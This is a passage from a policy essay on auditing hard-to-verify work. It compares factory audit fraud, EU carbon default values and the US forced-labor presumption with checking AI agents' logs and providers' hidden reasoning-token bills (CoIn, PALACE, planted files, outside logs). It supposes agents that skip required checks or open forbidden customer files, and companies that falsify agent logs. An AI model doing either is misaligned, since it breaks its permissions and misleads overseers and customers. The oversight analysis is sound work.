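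The researchers would also need a sample of jobs in which agents broke a rule, including jobs that customers rejected. They would then have to find out how many of those breaches customers could have discovered from the result alone. Checking results and imposing liability might be enough for most work if customers could find nine in ten breaches, but if they could find only one in ten, even perfect enforcement of liability would leave most breaches unaddressed. The study should report skipped checks and forbidden data access separately, because the answer could well differ between them.

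## Whether evidence from the inspected party can be trusted

Comparing agents' records with their instructions reveals hidden breaches only if the records are true. The research firm writes the log of its own agent's work, and the provider counts the tokens it bills for. Factory auditors have long faced the same problem, because most of what they read and hear during a short visit comes from the factory's managers.

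### Records that favor the factory

Jason Judd and Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University reported in The Conversation in 2020 that more than half of 31,652 factory audits in China and India over seven years rested on falsified or unreliable information. Their team used confidential audit data shared by clothing companies, suppliers and others. Across all 40,458 audits in the study, the share was about 45 percent, which implies a rate below 30 percent for the other 11 countries combined.

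The errors favored the factories. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Careless bookkeeping would probably have made some factories look worse than they were, so this pattern points to deliberate deception.

The summary doesn't explain how the researchers told reliable audits from unreliable ones. Auditors usually judge this by comparing pieces of evidence. If the time sheets list Sunday as a day off but a production log shows 400 shirts sewn that day, at least one of them is false. Auditors can also compare workers' answers. An auditor in Thailand and Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that coached workers deny working overtime, so the auditor asks whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday.

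Comparisons like these detect only inconsistencies. A factory that falsified all its records consistently would look reliable, which would make the true share of false audits higher than 45 percent. On the other hand, some unreliable records may be badly kept rather than falsified.

Other accounts of the research give different figures. The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* reports that data from a leading auditing company, covering factories in 12 countries, was untrustworthy 41 percent of the time. ICIJ's *audits aimed at flagging labor abuses are designed to fail investigation finds* says that almost a third of the audits were falsified. The lower figure probably leaves out audits that were unreliable but showed no clear signs of fraud. Even at the lower rate, a buyer could not take any single audit on trust.

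Kuruvilla's 2021 book also found that a supplier's audit scores did not predict how well it complied with buyers' rules, according to a review by Riles (2021), in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*

### Why suppliers deceive auditors

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) explains that buyers who learn of violations at a factory may watch it more closely or stop buying from it, which gives suppliers a strong reason to pass audits by any means. Workers may help them pass because they fear losing their jobs if buyers cancel orders.

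Transparentem interviewed workers from nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, away from work and without their employers' knowledge. At most of the sites, workers described efforts to deceive auditors. At one Indian mill, several said that managers locked workers under 18 in a room until the auditors left. A young worker in Myanmar said her manager put her on night shifts because auditors came during the day.

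Some of the deception produced records that looked compliant. Nepali workers at a Malaysian factory had paid recruiters at least nine times Nepal's legal limit of 10,000 rupees, but their receipts showed exactly 10,000. At another Malaysian factory, two workers said that deductions to repay recruiters disappeared from pay slips after an audit, and that workers then had to pay the recruiters directly. The factory denied making such deductions.

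Buyers responded by ordering new audits, including at every Myanmar factory in the investigation. None of the Myanmar audits found a current worker under 18. But one company told Transparentem that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit.

These interviews can't show how common deception is, because the investigators were looking into other abuses, did not ask everyone the same questions, and heard denials from several of the companies. But auditors describe similar behavior. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors from 16 countries, which Transparentem cites, 40 percent said they had met workers who seemed coached.

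Suppliers can also hire consultants to coach them to pass audits, and Riles singles out the book's account of Chinese consultants who do this. According to Transparentem, some consultants have created documents for whole teams of workers who did not exist.

More inspections may make matters worse. *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* presents an economic model in which, under certain conditions, more auditing leads a supplier to put more effort into hiding problems and less into preventing harm. Publishing bad results can have the same effect, but AsiaGlobal Online notes that leaving audit results unpublished keeps errors from coming to light.

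A research firm that could lose a client over any recorded breach would have a similar reason to record fewer of them. Deception would be easier for the firm than for a factory in one respect, because a few engineers could change the software that writes every log, while a false payroll needs clerks and coached workers, any of whom might talk. But the firm would have less control over the evidence than a factory does, because the provider and the databases hold records of the same run. Because of these differences, the Cornell figures are a reason to worry about incentives but can't be used to estimate how many agent logs are false.

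### Paying for text that customers can't read

Customers have even less evidence when they check what they were billed for hidden reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, by Sun and colleagues, gives several reasons why providers conceal this text. It is long and full of false starts, so it could overwhelm users. It could also help competitors copy the model or help attackers get around its safeguards. Hiding the intermediate steps also lets a provider change its models and tools without disturbing customers.

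Providers still charge for the hidden text because the model has to generate it like any other output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of one request for OpenAI's o4-mini model to solve a short algebra problem about a ship and a current.

| Part of the request | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Question | 130 |
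| Hidden reasoning | 2,624 |
| Visible answer | 326 |
| Total | 3,080 |

The customer could read only 11 percent of the output they paid for. If the provider had reported 3,624 hidden tokens instead, the customer would have seen the same answer and paid about a third more for output.

Small errors in reported token counts can be expensive in large jobs. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. They estimate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30 percent would have added more than $12,000.

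Customers cannot work out the length of the reasoning from the length of the text. Sun and colleagues trained simple neural networks to predict the length of the reasoning for four kinds of task. The predictions came within 25 percent of the true length for only 20 to 29 percent of answers.

### Committing to the hidden text

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit in which an outsider inspects samples of the reasoning while most of it stays secret. The provider commits to the hidden text before it knows which parts the auditor will choose.

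The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of a few hundred tokens. It then uses software that the auditor selects to turn each token, and the block around it, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. These lists form the token's fingerprint. The provider hashes every fingerprint, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. It sends the root to the auditor. After that, the provider can't alter, add or remove a token without changing the root.

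To check one of the eight tokens, the auditor asks for its fingerprint and three other hashes, one from each level below the root. If the root recalculated from these matches the original, the token was part of the text the provider committed to. If the text had 1,000 tokens, each check would need only ten other hashes.

The root keeps the provider from changing what it committed to, but it can't show that the text was genuine reasoning. CoIn therefore adds two small neural networks. One scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other scores how relevant the block is to the answer. By default, the audit starts with 30 percent of the blocks. If the scores are too low, the auditor checks more blocks until the result is acceptable or none are left. If the result is still unacceptable, the auditor flags the bill and the customer can ask to see the reasoning.

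CoIn works best when a provider inflates its token count heavily. Its stronger version detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated bills when false tokens outnumbered real ones three to one, but only 40.1 percent when 10 percent of the tokens were forged. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider has less reason to cheat on such a small scale. That is true of a single bill, but a provider that adds 10 percent to every count gains as much as one that quadruples one count in thirty.

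Repeated audits would catch more fraud but also raise more false alarms. If each audit had an independent 40.1 percent chance of detecting the fraud, five would have a 92 percent chance of detecting it at least once. If 10 percent of honest bills failed, five audits would flag an honest provider at least once 41 percent of the time. An auditor would therefore need to compare a provider's failure rate with the rate for honest bills rather than treat one failure as proof.

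False alarms are likely because genuine reasoning can digress. The network that compared blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12 percent of genuine samples, and the one that compared tokens with blocks wrongly rejected about 17 percent. These are not the full audit's overall error rates, because the audit gives an accurate bill several chances to pass.

Providers would also lose some secrecy. Audits of honest bills exposed the fingerprints of 38 to 49 percent of the blocks on average, depending on block size. In a test with mathematical problems, a language model used the exposed material to reconstruct much of the meaning, though not the wording. Since CoIn works only if the provider cooperates, this loss of secrecy could keep providers from adopting it.

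### Predicting how long the reasoning should be

Wang and colleagues' own method, PALACE, requires less from the provider. The provider releases a set of example questions with the full reasoning and answers, and the auditor uses them to train a small language model. A customer who doubts a bill submits the question and the answer. Software identifies the subject, such as mathematics or medicine, and the model estimates how many hidden tokens the answer should have taken. If the billed count is too far from the estimate, the auditor flags it.

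With one of the models tested, the estimate came within 33 percent of the true count for 87 percent of general questions. That share fell to between 59 and 62 percent for mathematics, coding and medicine. Even within that margin, an estimate for the algebra problem could be anywhere from about 1,760 to 3,490 tokens.

PALACE is more useful for a month of bills than for a single one, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. In the same tests, its estimated total for each subject was off by about 6 to 14 percent. A customer who spends $100,000 a month on hidden reasoning could still miss an overcharge of several thousand dollars. The method also depends on honest examples from the provider.

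*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more precise way to combine evidence when an auditor can read the text. For each reply, the auditor takes the reported number of tokens and subtracts the number the text should need on average. A running score starts at 1 and rises or falls with each difference. If each extra token has a weight of 0.1, a reply with two extra tokens multiplies the score by 1.2, and a reply with two too few multiplies it by 0.8.

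If every reply has two extra tokens, the score passes 20 after 17 replies. If the errors alternate between two tokens too many and two too few, the score slowly falls. As long as the auditor's estimates are right on average, an honest provider has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how many replies the auditor checks. The test can detect a small but steady overcharge that would look harmless on any single bill. It can't detect overcharging for hidden reasoning, because the auditor has no text to compare with the count.

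In *Token Inflation*, Hoque and colleagues (2026) studied three auditing methods, including CoIn and PALACE, and found that audits can miss large overbilling when they rely on evidence the provider controls. Du and colleagues use signed receipts to match bills with calls, but these have the same limit unless attestation or a proof of the computation supports the token count.

Evidence from the agents themselves may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute expected.

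### Testing a service as a customer

An auditor can avoid relying on the provider's records by buying the service and examining what it delivers, much as the undercover passengers did with taxis in Athens. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes such tests of official services and ten companies that resell access to models. The tests found downgraded models and charges that differed from the expected price. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of resellers that found billing deviations of up to 62.8 percent.

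Chen and colleagues tested for a different practice, in which a provider secretly lengthens a model's answers. The customer receives all the tokens on the bill, so even a perfect token count would not expose the practice. Their audit uses only the service's answers. On four open models, it detected the practice 85.1 percent of the time on average, with false-alarm rates below 2 percent. It then flagged 7 of 15 commercial services.

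At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, 15 honest services would produce less than one false flag on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. But real services may behave differently from laboratory models. The researchers also count any undisclosed change that lengthens the billed output, even if the provider made it to improve the answers. The flags are a good reason to ask those companies what they changed, but they don't prove that the companies meant to overcharge.

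By buying the service, the auditor can learn about a company's usual practice but not whether an agent opened the retailer's customer file last March, because the auditor was not part of that run.

### Interviews away from the factory

Workers are the best witnesses to much of what factory records leave out. In India, 28 percent of the workers ELEVATE surveyed reported experiencing sexual harassment, but only 0.8 percent of its audits detected inhumane treatment, a gap similar to the one in Bangladesh. A former manager at a European clothing brand told Human Rights Watch that workers interviewed inside a factory often gave identical answers, and that interviewing them elsewhere was key to getting credible information.

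Such interviews take more time than ordinary audits allow, because auditors have to travel to workers' homes and plan how to protect them from retaliation. The interviews can also miss people who have already left. An auditor in Indonesia had heard that factories ended the contracts of pregnant workers but could not confirm it, because the women no longer worked there.

A complaint line costs less than audits and stays open between them. A detailed complaint can lead an inspector to a specific locked door or missing payment, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence of good conditions where workers fear dismissal. Judd and Kuruvilla argue for a larger role for workers and unions. They cite a separate Cornell analysis in which compliance with safety and labor laws rose significantly when workers could bargain with managers.

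The nearest counterpart in agent work is a complaint from an employee of the research firm or the provider. An engineer might know that the token counter overcounts, or that managers told staff to delete certain log entries. Employees are less likely to know about one run among thousands, so protecting whistleblowers would help more against a deliberate policy than against a single opened file.

### The binding accord in Bangladesh

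In April 2013, the Rana Plaza garment factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers, even though auditors had visited factories there. Within weeks, clothing brands and global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually covered more than 1,600 factories.

The Accord changed who produced the evidence and what happened after an inspection. Its own engineers inspected the buildings, so factories did not choose their inspectors, and it published the findings along with repair plans. Workers could file safety complaints and refuse dangerous work. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. One brand settled such a case in 2018 for $2.3 million.

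This approach suited building safety because a manager can coach a worker or rewrite a payroll overnight, but can't thicken a thin concrete column before an engineer arrives. Wages and harassment leave no such physical evidence. The Accord also followed a disaster that had made it very hard for brands to refuse, and it had no randomly chosen comparison group like the one in Gujarat, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later improvement it caused.

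A similar agreement for agents could let named outsiders, such as a retailers' trade association, demand an inspection and enforce the remedy. The inspectors could examine lasting features, such as which accounts can open which folders. Like the engineers, they would get stronger evidence from how the system is built than from what its owner says about past runs. But the research firm could change its permissions the day after an inspection far more easily than a factory could remove a column.

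### Cotton that carries its origin

Some products keep physical traces of how or where they were made. Cotton fiber, for example, contains oxygen from the water the plant took up. About one in 500 oxygen atoms is a heavier form, or isotope, called oxygen-18, and its share in rainwater varies with climate, altitude and distance from the sea. A laboratory can measure this and other isotopes in the fiber and compare the results with samples from known fields.

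Origin matters because, since June 2022, United States law has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labor and has barred them unless the importer proves otherwise. A supplier can forge a certificate saying that its cotton grew in Texas, but it can't easily change the isotopes in the fiber. Isotope testing turns origin from what Jahn and colleagues call a Potemkin attribute into an ordinary credence attribute, because a laboratory can now detect it in the finished product even though a shopper can't.

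The test has limits. Fields on opposite sides of a border can give similar results if their water and weather are similar. Blending also hides small amounts of cotton from another region. Suppose cotton from one region measures between 29 and 31 on some scale, with an average of 30, and cotton from another measures 24. A shirt with 10 percent of the second kind would measure about 29.4, which is within the normal range for the first. The isotopes also show only where the cotton grew, not whether the people who picked it were free to leave, which is why the law needs its presumption about the region.

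Data can carry a trace too if its owner plants one. Mapmakers have added invented streets to their maps so that they could recognize copies. The retailer could likewise add invented customers to its file. If their names then appeared in someone else's report, that would be strong evidence of copying. This probably wouldn't have worked for the cargo-bike report, because it contained only totals.

### Logs held by the other side

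For most agent work, the best evidence outside the inspected company's control comes from logs kept by the systems the agent contacted. Each kind of log covers a different part of a run.

| Who holds the log | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed database | The searches made through the research firm's account | Whether the agent compared the results |
| A website | That someone requested a page at a certain time | Which agent it was, if it looked like an ordinary browser |
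| An outside storage company | That an account opened the customer file | What happened to the contents, or who used other copies |
| A bank or card network | Who was paid, how much and when | What the payment bought, including how many tokens |

The database's log is the most useful for checking whether the agent followed the analyst's instruction to use a second source. A complete outside log can expose a search the agent invented and can also prove that it skipped one. If the log contains no searches from the firm's account that week, the agent did not search the database through that account, although it could have used saved results from an earlier run.

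An outside log is independent only if another company controls it. If the research firm runs the shared drive, the drive's log is still the firm's own evidence. The other company may also gain from misreporting. For example, a database provider that charges per search could overstate the number of searches. But the research firm pays for those searches and has a reason to dispute an inflated count, so agreement between the two logs is stronger evidence than either log alone. Agreement doesn't add this assurance if both companies profit from hiding a breach.

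Getting these logs may be hard. A website has little reason to search its records for a stranger, and a database company may owe its customers confidentiality. The bicycle maker could deal with the confidentiality problem in its contract by having the research firm authorize the database company to release the relevant entries. The bicycle maker would need to request the entries before the database company deletes them.

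Hidden reasoning has no counterparty of this kind, because the model generates it without contacting anyone. If the provider rents its chips, their owner could supply a rough upper limit on the number of tokens generated. For example, if a chip can produce at most 3.6 million tokens an hour, a provider that bills for 5 million from one hour on that chip has overstated the count. But a provider could still bill for 2.2 million tokens when the chip produced 2 million and stay under the limit.

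### Back-checking agents' records

Researchers could test how far to trust agent logs by comparing them with outside logs. They would draw a random sample of runs from many companies, then ask each company for its complete records and ask the databases, websites and payment companies the agents used for theirs. Mismatches would suggest that a company had left out actions that appear only in the outside logs or invented actions that appear only in its own. Some mismatches would come from inaccurate clocks or lost data, so the researchers would first need to measure how often this happens by running test agents whose actions they already knew.

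The number of entries to check depends on how common false ones are. If 29 percent were false, the same share as the pollution readings in Gujarat, checking ten entries from a company would give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. If only one entry in 1,000 were false, the researchers would need to check about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance.

They could also warn a randomly chosen half of the companies that outsiders would check their logs. If false entries were rare in both halves, regulators could rely on company logs for most purposes and save outside checks for disputes. If false entries were common only among the unwarned companies, the prospect of outside checks would be deterring much of the falsification, and regulators would have to continue the checks. If false entries were common in both halves, company logs would need outside confirmation before anyone relied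 on them.

This study would cover searches, visits and payments but not hidden tokens. To check hidden token counts, an independent team would need access to the provider's systems, where it could count the tokens in a random sample of requests and compare the totals with the bills. The provider would have to finalize its counts before learning which requests the team had chosen.

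## Who should bear the cost when a property cannot be verified

Outside logs and sampled token counts will leave some questions open. Suppose a storage company's log shows that the research firm's account opened the retailer's customer file, but no surviving record shows why. If the retailer has the burden of proving misuse, the firm wins because it kept no record. If the firm has the burden of proving it had permission, it loses, even if it did nothing wrong and its logging software had crashed. The burden of proof also affects behavior long before any dispute, because a company that benefits from missing evidence has little reason to collect it.

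Two trade rules put the burden on the company that wants to sell. An American law bars certain goods unless the importer shows that they weren't made with forced labor. A European rule lets goods in without emissions data but charges for them as if their emissions were fairly high.

### The forced-labor presumption

The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act presumes that goods were made with forced labor if they were made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on a government list. Officials do not have to find forced labor themselves. According to US Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*, the presumption holds unless the agency's head finds otherwise on "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

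An importer can either show that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, so that the law does not apply, or accept the link and show that the workers were free. The second is much harder because isotope tests and shipping papers show only where cotton came from. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* notes that CBP may detain even goods made in other countries if their materials trace back to Xinjiang at any level of the supply chain.

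CBP now releases a far smaller share of the shipments it stops. By December 2023 it had stopped 6,315 and released 2,724, or 43 percent, according to CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that CBP released about 6.5 percent of the roughly 7,325 it stopped in fiscal year 2025. Officials may have become better at picking suspicious shipments, or more importers may have given up. CBP's public figures don't separate goods with no link to Xinjiang from goods whose importers rebutted the presumption, so we can't tell from them how often importers prove that workers were free.

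Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), counts 17,651 detained shipments from fiscal 2025 through April 2026, with 10,959 denied entry. That total is hard to reconcile with Troutman's because it would mean more than 10,000 shipments were detained in the last seven months of that period. In both counts, most of the goods did not get in.

If Holland & Knight's figures are right, the average detained shipment was worth about $16,700. An importer that would have to spend $20,000 tracing its suppliers would abandon such a shipment even if it was clean. The burden therefore falls hardest on small shipments.

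None of these numbers shows whether fewer people work under forced labor. A Chinese supplier can send cotton from other regions to the United States and sell Xinjiang cotton in countries that don't check where it was grown.

### Default emissions values

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has charged importers since January 2026 for the carbon dioxide released in making steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer and some other goods. Importers can declare a plant's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has confirmed them. Otherwise they must use a default value, which the European Commission sets for each product and country.

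Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025) reproduces the Commission's reasons for how it sets these default values. A default lower than an importer's true emissions would defeat the purpose of the charge, so the Commission starts from the country's average and adds a mark-up to allow for plants that emit more than average. Where it lacks reliable data, it can use the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product. A manufacturer who can't say where an ingredient came from gets the dirtiest country's value, so there is no advantage in pretending not to know.

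The mark-up is 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The table illustrates it with invented numbers. Plants in one country emit an average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, so a 30 percent mark-up makes the default 2.6 tonnes. Carbon costs €80 a tonne. The example leaves out the deduction that importers get while European producers still receive free emission permits.

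| Per tonne of steel | Clean plant | Average plant | Dirty plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual emissions (tonnes) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Charge on actual emissions | €96 | €160 | €240 |
| Charge on the default | €208 | €208 | €208 |
| Gain from measuring | €112 | €48 | −€32 |

If verification costs €20,000 a year, it pays off for the clean plant once the plant exports about 180 tonnes, and for the average plant at about 420. It never pays off for the dirty plant, because the default understates that plant's emissions by 0.4 tonnes. The Commission would have to set the default at 3 tonnes or more to remove that advantage.

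A regulator could also set the default to the average emissions of the plants that don't measure, so that it rises as cleaner plants start measuring. Suppose three plants emit 1, 2 and 3 tonnes, and measuring is free. The default starts at 2, so the cleanest plant measures. The average of the other two is 2.5, so the middle plant measures as well, and the default becomes 3. In practice, the process stops when the gain from measuring no longer covers the cost.

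### What the defaults have done so far

Small exporters often pay less if they use default emission values instead of measuring their own emissions. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that this may be the case for Chinese exporters of flat steel that ship under 550 tonnes a year in 2026, or under 350 tonnes in 2034. A clean producer below the threshold that uses the default values pays for emissions it didn't cause.

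Those two thresholds are surprisingly close together. The deduction for free permits depends on how much efficient European plants emit, as Silva (2026) explains in *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*. A foreign plant that emits more than its deduction covers pays the full carbon price on the difference, so the incentive to measure is probably already strong. Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* instead assumes that importers owe 2.5 percent of the full amount, which puts the 2026 charge on Chinese cold-rolled stainless steel at only about €11.60 a tonne, against €463 at full implementation. Measuring would save almost nothing in 2026 if the charge worked that way.

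Many producers who want to measure their emissions can't find a verifier. By 30 June 2026, only three national accreditation bodies in the EU had begun to accept applications from verifiers based outside the EU, Shanghai Metals Market reports. *Verification of emission*, on Luxembourg's environment portal, advises importers to plan on using default values for 2026 and says the mark-up starts low because a shortage of verifiers is expected. Until there are enough verifiers, default values penalise producers for a shortage they cannot fix.

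Exporters can also redirect goods instead of cleaning up production. Neder calculates that Chinese exporters' goods would incur €1,385 million a year in fees by 2034 if their emissions matched the national average, but only €303 million if China sent its cleanest products to Europe. Flat steel covered by the charge is only 0.8 percent of the country's output, so China has plenty of dirtier steel to sell elsewhere, and total emissions need not fall. These figures are modeled estimates of how much diversion is possible, not how much has happened. On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to strengthen the Commission's powers against such "resource shuffling" (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*).

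Setting the defaults has been a political fight. A market source told S&P Global that European steelmakers wanted the highest possible values, especially for China, and had largely got them. The mark-up for fertilizer was only 1 percent, which Fertilizers Europe (2025), the producers' association, said would significantly weaken the mechanism. Farm groups, who buy the fertilizer, told Agriland they appreciated the reduction and wanted the whole charge postponed. EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that some traders called the underlying data "illogical". The Commission later had to add values missing from its list.

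Britain has chosen a gentler default for the charge it will introduce in 2027, which is one global average for each product. If that average were 1.6 tonnes in the example above, the clean plant would still gain €32 a tonne by measuring, but the average plant would pay more if it measured, so it would stay on the default.

The EU is extending its approach before it knows the results. The December agreement, which still needs formal adoption, would add 417 products from 2028 and raise the annual value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Importers don't have to file their first declarations until 30 September 2027, according to Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, so nobody can count before then how many producers decided to measure their emissions.

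### Missing receipts and missing log entries

Customers and regulators could treat agent work the same way. The rules described here are inferences from the trade cases, and nobody has tested them on agents.

The simplest rule is to refuse payment for usage without a signed receipt. If a provider bills $18 for a run but has signed receipts for only $15, the customer pays $15. A provider can easily avoid that loss, because signing a receipt takes almost no time. The rule would stop unsupported charges, but a provider could still sign a receipt with a false count.

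Hidden reasoning needs something closer to a default emissions value. A contract could set a standard number of hidden tokens for each kind of task and let the provider charge for more if it proves that the model generated them. The amount at stake in a single answer is too small to justify a proof. If the standard for the algebra problem described earlier were 2,000 tokens and the model used 2,624, the provider would recover a quarter of a cent at $4 per million tokens, while proving the count with Solberg's system would cost several cents. It would therefore make sense for the provider to prove the counts only for a sample of a month's requests and apply the result to the whole bill.

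A stricter rule would treat unlogged access to protected data as a breach. If the storage company's log recorded the research firm's account opening the customer file, and the firm's own log had no matching entry, the firm would be liable unless it could show that the retailer had agreed. The retailer would not have to identify the run or prove what the agent did with the names. European privacy law already places a similar burden of proof on organizations. The General Data Protection Regulation requires them to be able to show that they follow its principles, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that an organization sued after a hack must prove that its security was adequate.

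The penalty for a missing entry has to be larger than the penalty for a recorded breach, or the rule will give firms a reason not to keep logs. Suppose a logged breach is always discovered and costs the firm $50,000, while outsiders discover only one unlogged breach in ten. Unless the penalty for unlogged access exceeds $500,000, the firm saves money by switching off its log. The rule also has no effect if no outsider recorded the access, so it would work better for files on another company's servers than for files on the firm's own.

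A milder version suits skipped checks. If the transcript contains no search of a second database, the bicycle maker could pay the research firm the lower price of an unchecked report. The bicycle maker doesn't need to accuse the firm of lying, and the firm can earn the higher price by keeping a record of the search.

### Default energy figures for unmeasured runs

Almost no customer can check how much energy an agent uses, which is a property of its process. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he gave no method. Two months later Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps and explained how it had measured this. The figure fell to 0.10 when Google counted only the active AI chips and left out idle machines, other components and cooling. The French company Mistral reported carbon and water instead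 of energy use, giving 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 milliliters of water for a 400-token reply from its Mistral Large 2 model.

Outside estimates vary far more. In February 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a typical question to OpenAI's GPT-4o used about 0.3 watt-hours, close to Altman's later number, but that a question with 100,000 tokens of text used around 40. Researchers at the University of Rhode Island estimated just over 18 watt-hours for a medium-length reply from GPT-5, about fifty times Altman's figure. Part of that gap comes from differences in model and length rather than disagreement.

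These figures are for single prompts or replies. Counting an eighteen-round agent run as eighteen prompts would give about 4 watt-hours with Google's figure and 324 with Rhode Island's. Neither estimate would be reliable, because the model rereads a longer history in each round.

EU law requires less than this. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most agents, to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they don't know it, they may estimate it from the computing resources they used. Providers must give the authorities this documentation if asked, but it doesn't have to include energy use per request or per agent task. Separate EU rules require larger data centers to report their total energy use each year, but that total doesn't show any one customer's share.

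A public buyer could therefore assign a default energy figure to providers that don't measure their runs. Suppose the default is 300 watt-hours per run, and a provider can show that its runs average 50. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a carbon charge of €80 a tonne, the lower figure would save the provider 0.8 cents per run, or €8,000 over a million runs. That might not cover the cost of verification. The buyer would get a stronger response by using the energy figures to rank bids, since a provider that failed to measure could then lose the whole contract.

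A default energy value per token would also discourage overbilling, because a provider that overstated its token count would raise the energy attributed to its service.

### Who could impose such rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the substantive rules or withholding information. Providers that don't follow an approved code of practice or a European standard must show that they comply by other adequate means, which places part of the burden of proof on them.

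These powers cover the company that supplies the model, not the research firm that uses it, and they do not let the Commission create a new duty to issue receipts.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, requires courts to presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The directive counts software as a product. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so the retailer could not claim under it for lost business.

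Contracts can change faster than legislation. A government department that buys agent services could state in its next tender that it will not pay for usage without receipts. An insurer could exclude losses from runs without logs, or charge more to cover them, and would have the expertise to decide which records count. A bank that spends millions on agents can insist on the same terms, whereas the bicycle maker would probably have to accept whatever the research firm offers. Small customers would benefit mainly if large ones made such terms standard. Outsiders such as the retailer would still depend on legislation, since no buyer has much reason to negotiate for them.

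### The case against

The fixed costs of verification weigh most on small companies. If a yearly audit costs $20,000, a firm with a million runs pays 2 cents for each, while a firm with 1,000 runs pays $20, more than three times the price of the clean run. Defaults could push the small firm out of the market even if its agents behave better. Under its carbon rules, the EU exempts importers who bring in no more than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. A similar threshold for agents would protect small firms, but it should depend on the sensitivity of the data as well as the number of runs, because a tiny firm can leak a large customer file.

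Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot issue receipts for copies on other people's computers. A duty on developers would therefore either exclude such models or have no effect. The duty would have to fall on whoever runs the copy and charges for it. Outsiders can check these hosts' work against the public weights, which would give the hosts one advantage over closed providers.

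Companies also worry that they will have to reveal trade secrets to avoid a penalty. Neder warns that importers may demand detailed emissions reports from their suppliers, although the EU doesn't require these in the declaration. Neder suggests that suppliers could instead cover the importer's risk with a cash deposit or bank guarantee. A research firm could likewise deposit money with a third party and keep its transcripts private unless a dispute arose. This protects secrets but favors firms with spare cash.

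The most serious objection is that such rules reward good paperwork. The Nepali workers in Transparentem's investigation had receipts that showed exactly the legal recruitment fee, and a rule that accepted receipts as proof would have cleared their employer. A research firm facing a large penalty for missing log entries has a strong incentive to write an entry for each file, and perhaps to invent the authorization too. Defaults therefore need some test of whether the evidence is true, such as comparison with outside logs or planted files, because otherwise they mostly change which documents companies produce.

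Innocent mistakes also matter. If software faults cause 99 in 100 gaps in access logs, presuming a breach would mean accusing 99 blameless firms for each guilty one. That could still be acceptable if the blameless firms could easily clear themselves, say by producing the retailer's written consent, but it would be unjust if the same fault had destroyed the only evidence.

### Evidence that would decide it

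The first full set of EU carbon declarations will show how many importers used verified data and how that share varies with importer size. If most large exporters measure their emissions and most small ones don't, the default works as an incentive, but small firms need an exemption or cheaper verification. Trade and production data would be needed to tell whether plants became cleaner or only sent their dirtier goods elsewhere. For the forced-labor law, CBP could publish how many shipments it released after receiving proof that the workers were free.

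Agent contracts would allow a better test, because a large buyer could assign terms at random. A government with several hundred agent contracts could put the receipt and logging rules into half of them. In both halves, it could plant marked files that agents should not open and count the breaches, compare the suppliers' logs with outside ones, and record prices and the number of small bidders. Fewer breaches at a modest extra cost would justify using the rules more widely. If the logs became fuller but the agents opened just as many planted files, the critics would be right about paperwork. If breaches fell but small bidders disappeared, the buyer could repeat the trial and pay for their verification, to find out whether the cost had driven them away.
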